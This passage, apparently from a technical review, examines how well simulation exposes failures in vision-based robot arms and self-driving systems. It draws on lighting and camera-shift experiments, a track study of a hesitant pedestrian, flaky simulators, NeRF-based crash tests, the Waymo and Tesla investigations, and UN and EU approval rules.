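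Liu and colleagues also tried all three kinds of change on a real robot arm with two cameras, using tasks of the form "put A into B" and 50 recorded demonstrations per task. Each kind of change made the arm fail, often with the same jerky, oscillating motion they had seen in simulation. Such failures can therefore happen outside the simulator, but all the rates in the tables come from simulation.

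### Bad vision or a fixed habit of motion

Rotating an object changes both the camera image and the movement that the task needs. A robot that has only learned to grasp upright bottles may recognise a fallen one and still have no suitable grasp for it. Liu and colleagues blame disrupted spatial reasoning, because the arm began with its usual movement and then put the object down in the wrong place, but a policy that had memorised the movement would behave in much the same way. Some rotations may also make a task impossible, such as putting something into a bowl that lies upside down. Some of the failures behind the 86% for π0.5 may therefore have been unavoidable, and having a person steer the arm by remote control from the same starting positions could show how many.

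Lighting and patches test vision better than rotations do, since neither a change in light nor a barcode lying flat on the table changes how the arm should move. For π0.5, the most harmful patch positions raised the failure rate by 42 percentage points and the most harmful lighting by eight. The changed image must have caused those failures. Rotations raised the failure rate by 40 points more than patches did, and bad vision and unsuitable movements are both plausible causes of that difference.

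Failures are harder to interpret when objects have been moved. Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, cite LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark on which four leading policies fell from at least 90% success to nearly zero after small changes to the tasks and the objects' positions. This could happen because the arm reaches for where the object used to be, or because the policy misjudges positions from an image.

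Fremont and colleagues could settle this kind of question for TaxiNet by giving the controller the aeroplane's true position. The same test is difficult here because a single network turns the image into a movement, so there is no separate estimate to replace. Researchers can, however, move the camera without changing the robot or the objects.

### Moving the camera

A moved camera can cause an error even if the policy recognises everything and moves well. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) explains that most of these policies see the scene from the camera's position but output movements relative to the robot's base, so they have to learn how the two positions are related. Suppose the camera swings 15 degrees around the centre of the table, and a cup stands 30 cm from that centre. A policy that still moves as if the camera were in its old position will reach about 8 cm to one side of the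 cup. In the paper's test, π0, the predecessor of π0.5, was trained from a single viewpoint, and a 15-degree shift cut its success rate to 6.3%. *WARP-VLA* (2026) gives the same explanation, and *AnyCamVLA* adds that the policies learn from flat images without information about the camera's position.

More cameras seem to make policies less sensitive to changes in camera position. In *VersaCamVLA* (2026), π0.5 had four views of the scene and lost only 16 points on average when the cameras moved to positions it hadn't trained on. A policy designed for changing camera set-ups lost 0.8 points in the same test.

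Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRe-VLA*, tested how moving a camera affects robot policies on a real arm, with one camera on its wrist and another beside the table. They trained π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T on 100 demonstrations per task with the table camera in one place, then moved that camera by up to 1.6 m. They drew three positions at random for each distance rather than searching for bad ones. π0.5 succeeded in nearly every run with the camera in its usual place, but in 66.7% of runs after a shift of 0.4 m and 13.3% after 1.6 m.

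At 1.6 m, only 10% of runs ended without the arm completing any useful step. In 76.7%, the arm did something competently but at the wrong time or to the wrong object. For example, it picked up a tape measure meant for a basket while the basket's lid was still closed. The wrist camera showed the tape measure, but only the table camera showed the lid.

The researchers then restored the old view without changing the policy. A depth camera measured how far away each pixel was, and a program turned the pixels into coloured points in space and drew them as they would look from the original position. A small network cleaned up the resulting image. The success rate at 1.6 m rose from 13.3% to 83.3%. The system also lets the arm keep moving while it computes the next actions, but this mainly saves time, so the restored view probably accounts for most of the improvement. *GS-VLA* (2026) also restored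 the familiar view, using Gaussian splatting, and recovered much of the performance that several unchanged policies had lost.

These experiments are good evidence that the policies could still perform the movements and failed because the image had changed. Habit probably explains what π0.5 did instead of the task. Once the table camera was no longer useful, the policy seems to have grasped whatever the wrist camera showed, as it had often done in training.

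### A lamp found in simulation

With a real lamp in mind, Watanabe and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation to search for spotlight settings that drove a robot arm far off its usual path and made it fail. Three numbers set the spotlight's colour, and three more set its intensity, height and beam angle. In three LIBERO suites, SmolVLA, a small open policy, succeeded 81.2%, 89.4% and 58.4% of the time under normal light. Random spotlights cut these rates to 15.4%, 7.8% and 22.4%, and optimised ones cut them to zero. In the worst run, the robot's hand strayed 115.5 cm from its normal path.

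Random light caused most of the drop in SmolVLA's performance, whereas it barely affected π0.5 in Eva-VLA. The two tests are not comparable, since Eva-VLA's bright spot has no colour setting and SmolVLA had trained without variation in colour.

After retraining on images with randomly altered colours, brightness and sharpness, SmolVLA did about as well under the optimised spotlight as under normal light. But it also succeeded on up to 90.5% of tasks when the images were grey, which suggests that it had learned to ignore colour. On a real arm under ordinary light, the retrained policies had to pick up either a red or a blue ball as instructed. They succeeded at most 48.8% of the time, about what an arm would score if it grasped reliably and chose between the two balls at random. The original SmolVLA succeeded 78.8% of the time.

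Watanabe and colleagues therefore trained another version, varying everything except hue. They took candidate lamp settings from the simulator, limited to red, green and blue light, and used the one that most harmed the real arm's performance. The new policy succeeded in 95.0% of 80 runs with the two balls under ordinary light and in 88.8% under the lamp. On a simpler task that didn't depend on colour, it succeeded in only 67.5% of 40 runs under the lamp, possibly because it had learned that task from 50 demonstrations instead of 240.

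## Evidence from test tracks and public roads

A photograph can confirm that a classifier mislabels an object, but checking a failure of a whole driving system, such as a collision, requires driving a real car through the same situation. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* describes such a check by researchers from Berkeley, a regional branch of the American Automobile Association and LG Electronics.

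### A hesitant pedestrian

In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection and meets a pedestrian who starts to cross the road, stops partway and then walks on. The starting positions and the walking speed of 1 m/s were fixed, so each test case consisted of three numbers. The pedestrian set off 7 to 15 seconds after the car, walked 4 to 7 m before stopping, and stood still for 1 to 3 seconds.

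The simulated scene was a copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The researchers drove around the site with lidar and cameras, turned the scans into a 3D model that included bumps and cracks in the road, and covered the model with textures from tens of thousands of photographs. Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from Baidu, controlled both the simulated car and the real one, a Lincoln MKZ.

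The centre of the car had to stay more than 2.5 m from the centre of the pedestrian. The car's centre is 2.1 m from its front bumper but only 0.95 m from its sides, so the car could break this rule while passing a pedestrian with a metre between them.

VerifAI drew 1,294 cases at random from a Scenic program, and 2% of them broke the rule in simulation. The researchers plotted the margins and picked seven cases to run on the track. Two had failed, three had passed but lay close to failures, and two had passed with only safe cases nearby. Another group of failures, in which the pedestrian set off late, was too hard to reproduce with the track's equipment.

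On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy on a low platform. Setting up took eight people half a day, and each run took 10 to 15 minutes, which is why there were only 23 runs.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to failures | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with only safe cases nearby | 2 | 5 | 0 |

On the track, 62.5% of the runs based on simulated failures were unsafe, and 93.3% of those based on safe simulations were safe. In one of the five unsafe runs the car hit the dummy, and in another it broke the rule by only 6 cm.

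If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, at least five of the six unsafe runs would fall among those eight less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because repeated runs of one case are not independent, but simulation evidently led the researchers to dangerous situations. The percentages are very uncertain. Even if the eight runs were independent, the true share could be anywhere from about 25% to 90%. The 93.3% also depends on how many clearly safe cases the researchers chose to include.

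Among the cases that were safe in simulation, only one run was unsafe on the track. The car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian. In simulation it had stayed 5.85 m away, farther than in one of the two cases chosen as clearly safe. The case had been classed as risky because similar timings had led to failures, so a tester should probably check the outcomes of similar cases as well as a case's own margin.

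### Why the track and the simulator disagreed

Track results varied a lot even when the researchers repeated the same case. In one case that they ran five times, the smallest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m, compared with 4.8 m in simulation. Part of the variation came from the equipment. The dummy could not start automatically, so someone watched a countdown and started it by hand. GPS errors could shift the car's starting point, the simulated lidar produced fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers on the track and in simulation.

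To separate timing errors from other errors, the researchers measured when and how the dummy had moved in four track runs, then simulated each run five times with those values. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod metric, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths in space and time. Two otherwise identical paths have a distance of 1 if they are 1 m apart at one point, or if one runs a second behind the other. On average, the real runs were 5.1 to 10.9 away from their simulations, while simulations of the same run were 1.1 to 3.7 away from each other.

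Even with the timing corrected, the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. The researchers conclude that their simulator is good enough to find cases worth testing but not to give guarantees about the real car.

They also replayed the six unsafe track runs to find out what had gone wrong in Apollo. In four, the planning software was at fault, typically because it kept switching between giving way and driving on. In one, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. Perception was the cause only in the run that ended in a collision, where Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. Apollo used lidar to detect obstacles, so even that collision is little evidence about mistakes in rendered camera images.

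### Tests that change when repeated

Some of the disagreement arises before anyone goes to a track, because a simulator can give different results for the same test. Software engineers call such tests flaky. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the problem in two ways. If f₁ to f_n are the margins from n runs of one test, its soft flakiness is

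max(f₁, …, f_n) − min(f₁, …, f_n).

A test is hard flaky if some of its runs pass and others fail. For example, if three runs had margins of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 m, the soft flakiness would be 0.9 m, and the test would also be hard flaky.

The experiments covered five combinations of simulator and driving system, three using CARLA and two using BeamNG. Between 1% and 74% of tests were hard flaky, depending on the combination and the requirement. Four of the five combinations exceeded 6% on at least one requirement. Simple lane-keeping tests had the lowest rates. Pylot, a driving system built from separate modules, was considerably less flaky than Transfuser, a single network that maps sensor data to controls.

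Some of the differing runs look realistic. In one test, the car narrowly avoided a bicycle on the first run and hit it on the second. Other differences are absurd, as when a car drove normally in its first run but in its fifth left the road, crossed a car park and crashed into a building.

Flakiness is especially troublesome in a search, because a search keeps the scenarios with the worst results. Suppose 1,000 harmless scenarios each have a 2% chance of ending in a collision through random variation. About 20 will fail on the first run, and usually none of those 20 will fail again on a second. About 2% of the simulated cases in the track study also failed. Most of those failures formed a cluster with similar timings, so they can't all be due to chance, but a few isolated ones could be.

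Running a test only once can also miss a failure. A scenario that fails in one run out of five has an 80% chance of passing a single test. When Amini and colleagues ran every test several times and kept the worst result, they found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. Some increase was inevitable because each test had more chances to fail, but single runs would still have missed those failures.

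Other groups report rates within the same wide range. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5% of its tests were flaky and discarded them. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn, 2025) found about a third of its CARLA driving scenarios potentially flaky, according to a summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). The summary lists bugs and the rendering engine among the causes. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds physics calculations and running several programs at once.

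Discarding flaky tests to get tidier results may throw away the most useful tests. A car that sometimes hits a bicycle and sometimes just misses it is in a dangerous situation, and real runs vary too. It seems better to repeat each suspected failure and report how often it recurs. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) discusses another remedy, running tests in two simulators and putting more trust in results on which they agree. This filters out faults found in only one simulator, but not faults that both share, such as images that are too clean.

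### Scenes rebuilt from recorded drives

Repeating a run doesn't help if the simulated images themselves cause the driving system to make errors, as CARLA's own images did in the *Cam2Sim* experiment. When testers rebuild a scene from a recorded drive, they can check for this by running the same system on both the recorded and simulated images and comparing its outputs.

Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroNCAP*, made this comparison. They fitted NeRFs to 14 drives of about 20 seconds each from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. They then removed the moving vehicles and put one back on a collision course with the test car. It stood in the car's lane, came towards it on the wrong side or crossed from the side. If the test car carried on unchanged, it would crash after about 4 seconds. The tests imitate those of Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards safety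 stars to new cars. A run without a collision scores 5, and a run with one scores

4 × max(0, 1 − v_i/v_r),

where v_i is the speed of the impact and v_r the speed it would have had if the car had done nothing. Braking from a 15 m/s impact to a 6 m/s one would earn 2.4 points.

Ljungbergh and colleagues tested UniAD and VAD, two networks that plan a path from camera images, with and without an extra program that shifts the planned path away from detected objects. For comparison, they built a simple rule that uses the same networks' detections and brakes if anything is within 2 m to either side of the car's line and less than 2 seconds ahead. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision.

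| Planner | Stationary vehicle | Oncoming vehicle | Crossing vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, UniAD's detections | 9.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Simple rule, VAD's detections | 6.0% | 100% | 100% |
| UniAD's own path | 87.8% | 98.4% | 79.6% |
| VAD's own path | 96.2% | 99.6% | 81.6% |
| UniAD, path shifted | 34.8% | 92.4% | 78.8% |
| VAD, path shifted | 28.7% | 73.6% | 49.8% |

The first column makes poor rendering an unlikely explanation for the crashes. The simple rule used the same networks' detections from the same rendered images and avoided more than 90% of the stationary vehicles, so the networks usually detected the obstacle and planned a path into it anyway. As on the track, planning was a bigger problem than perception. Rendering could still have contributed, because the planning half of each network also uses internal signals that don't appear in its list of detected objects.

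Ljungbergh and colleagues measured the effect of rendering directly by replaying the original drives, once with the recorded images and once with rendered versions. The detection score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many objects a network finds with how accurately it describes them. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next 3 seconds.

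| | Recorded images | Rendered images |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, detection score | 0.490 | 0.489 |
| VAD, detection score | 0.449 | 0.413 |
| UniAD, path error | 1.16 m | 1.24 m |
| VAD, path error | 1.01 m | 1.16 m |

These differences are small, particularly for UniAD's detections, but a detector can score the same on recordings and renderings while making different mistakes. If it misses ten cars out of a hundred in the recordings and a different ten in the renderings, an adversarial search would look for the ten missed in the renderings, even though the detector would not miss them on the road. Ruling this out would require comparing the two sets of images one by one, as Leclerc and colleagues did with objects in their studio.

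The comparison also covers only the drives as they happened. Once a vehicle has been moved into the car's path, there is no recording to compare with, so Ljungbergh and colleagues could check only whether the networks detected it. Detection rates at 5 to 25 m were mostly above 80%, though VAD detected only 64% of crossing vehicles at 15 to 25 m. The images get worse when the car strays far from the recorded route or comes very close to another vehicle, as happens just before a crash. The renderer also can't handle rain or pedestrians, so it could not recreate the hesitant pedestrian from the track.

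Later driving models have done better. *VaViM and VaVAM* (2025) reports a score of 2.38 with oncoming vehicles, compared with 1.44 for VAD with its path shifted. The higher score is still less than half the maximum.

### Worlds that nobody recorded

Vehicle developers have since turned to generative models, which produce video of drives that never took place. In 2025, the British company Wayve presented GAIA-2, which generates matching views from several cameras and lets the user set the weather and the positions of other vehicles. In February 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, announced a model based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates camera and lidar data. Waymo's examples included an elephant on the road and a tornado.

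Such models could simulate many scenes that a fleet of cars seldom meets. But a developer can replay only what someone has recorded, so the comparison that Ljungbergh and colleagues made for ordinary traffic can't be made for the tornado. A close match on ordinary traffic is weak evidence about the tornado, because the model has learned from little or no real footage of such scenes.

In *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (2020), Wong, Zhang and colleagues at Uber's self-driving group left out simulated images because they considered the gap between simulated and real sensor data too large. They trained a network on pairs of true scenes and the real perception and prediction system's output, so that it learned to imitate the system's mistakes. Given a map and boxes for the road users, the network returns the boxes and predicted paths that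 the real system would probably have produced.

The network from Wong and colleagues can output objects that aren't there, unlike the one Sadeghi and colleagues trained for a similar purpose, because it processes every point on the map rather than only the real objects. A tester can therefore see a car brake hard for an object that doesn't exist. The method suits tests of planning, which caused most of the problems in the track runs and in NeuroNCAP, but not tests of the camera.

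### A crossing lorry and a towed pickup

Accidents on public roads provide evidence from outside simulation, but their causes are hard to establish. In May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove under the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway, killing the car's driver. Alcorn and colleagues suggested that an unusual view of the lorry may explain the crash. This is plausible, because a car's cameras mostly capture lorries from behind on a highway.

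The official investigations had a different emphasis. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates major US transport accidents, reported in 2017 that the lorry driver had failed to give way and that the car's driver had relied too heavily on the automation, which Autopilot's design had allowed. It also found that the system was not designed to identify a lorry crossing the car's path, and did not do so. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its case in January 2017 without finding a defect. It considered that such systems could not be expected to brake for crossing traffic.

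The two explanations partly agree, since the system in Florida was not built to handle a side view of a lorry. That differs from the pose experiments, where the classifier was supposed to recognise a bus from any angle and failed at some of them. In Florida, an attentive driver could also have braked. Testing the suggestion by Alcorn and colleagues would require showing the same system lorries from behind and from the side in the same light.

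A second case resembles the pose experiments more closely. In December 2023, two of Waymo's driverless cars hit the same pickup truck in Phoenix within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup extended across two lanes. Waymo explained in its February 2024 recall report that its software had wrongly predicted the pickup's motion because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. The recall covered 444 vehicles, and Waymo had already updated their software.

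In this case the orientation of an object did cause the collisions, and the second one suggests that the error was repeatable. A search for wrong labels could have missed the error, because a system can label a pickup correctly and still expect it to drive off in the direction it faces. A closed-loop search over the angle of a towed vehicle would have been more likely to find it, but only if someone had thought to include a tow truck.

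### Glare, fog and dust

Four reported crashes in poor visibility prompted NHTSA to begin investigating a perception problem in Tesla's camera-only Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024. In March 2026, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. According to Electrek (2026), this is the last stage before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall.

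NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one fatal and another involving an injury, and six more incidents that may be related. Tesla had added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes of this kind, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla estimated that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine listed crashes.

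The alleged defect includes the failure to warn the driver as well as the failure to see the vehicle ahead. The sun can blind any camera, but the driver can take over if the system reports the problem in time. Tests on single images don't measure whether it does, but a closed-loop test could, with a requirement such as "whenever the cameras can't see as far as the car's stopping distance, the system must alert the driver within a second". The simulator would need realistic glare and fog, and drivers' reaction times would have to come from another source.

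In July, NHTSA asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how far away its system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. Simulator developers could use those distances to check whether the same system stops detecting a simulated car at the same distance. NHTSA also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what the company knew about the limits of using cameras alone.

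Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but on 6 August NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline for part of one answer to 23 September. This appears to be the latest official step, and it does not determine whether there will be a recall.

### What crash reports leave out

Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles may sound like very few, but neither number gives a risk. For that, one needs the distance driven in the same conditions, which is called exposure. With c for the share of crashes that happen in glare and m for the share of kilometres driven in glare, a kilometre in glare is more dangerous than another kilometre by a factor of

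(c/m) ÷ [(1 − c)/(1 − m)].

Crash reports alone are not enough to tell whether a system crashes more often in glare, because the crash rate also depends on how far the system drives in glare. Suppose 5% of a system's crashes happen in glare. If it drives 1% of its kilometres in glare, its crash rate per kilometre is 5.2 times as high there as in other conditions, but if it drives 5% of them in glare, the two rates are equal.

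The monthly mileage requested in the July letter is broken down by vehicle model and driving mode, including manual driving, but not by visibility. It could be used to calculate a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but not for FSD in glare or fog. Because glare blinds people too, even a crash rate for glare would need to be compared with the rate for people driving similar cars in similar light.

The number of crashes is uncertain as well. Tesla told NHTSA about gaps in its data and labelling, which the agency believes may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA opened a separate audit (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025) because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, point out that federal records of such crashes are partly blacked out, which limits what outsiders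 can learn from them.

A system can be on before a crash without causing it. The FSD investigation counts crashes in which the system was active at any time in the preceding 15 seconds, so the driver may already have taken over. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* describes a Tesla that ran into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman. The NTSB found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

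Crashes also provide little evidence of how often failures found in rendered scenes occur on real roads. If a search finds 1,000 failing scenes and one resembles a later crash, the other 999 may be harmless or may not have happened yet. Estimating the rate would require records of the times cars handled such scenes safely, which crash reports don't include.

### Simulation as evidence for approval

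European and UN rules accept simulation as part of the evidence that an automated vehicle is safe, if the manufacturer shows that the simulator can be trusted. UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant attention. It allows simulation especially for situations difficult to create on a track or road. The manufacturer has to show what the simulator covers, that it is valid for the scenario concerned, and how its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation can't replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

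The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, requires an assessment of what the simulator can do, how accurately it reproduces real data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The manufacturer must also estimate the uncertainty of the results. The approval authority's technical experts can examine this work and have tests repeated if the simulated and physical results don't match well enough.

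Neither regulation sets a single figure for how closely simulated and physical results must match. By the standard of UN Regulation No. 157, the GoMentum study would support simulation only of a pedestrian who hesitates at that one intersection. Even there, the largest differences between its simulated and real paths were roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds. A manufacturer that wanted to rely on simulated fog or glare would need to compare the simulations with physical tests in those conditions.
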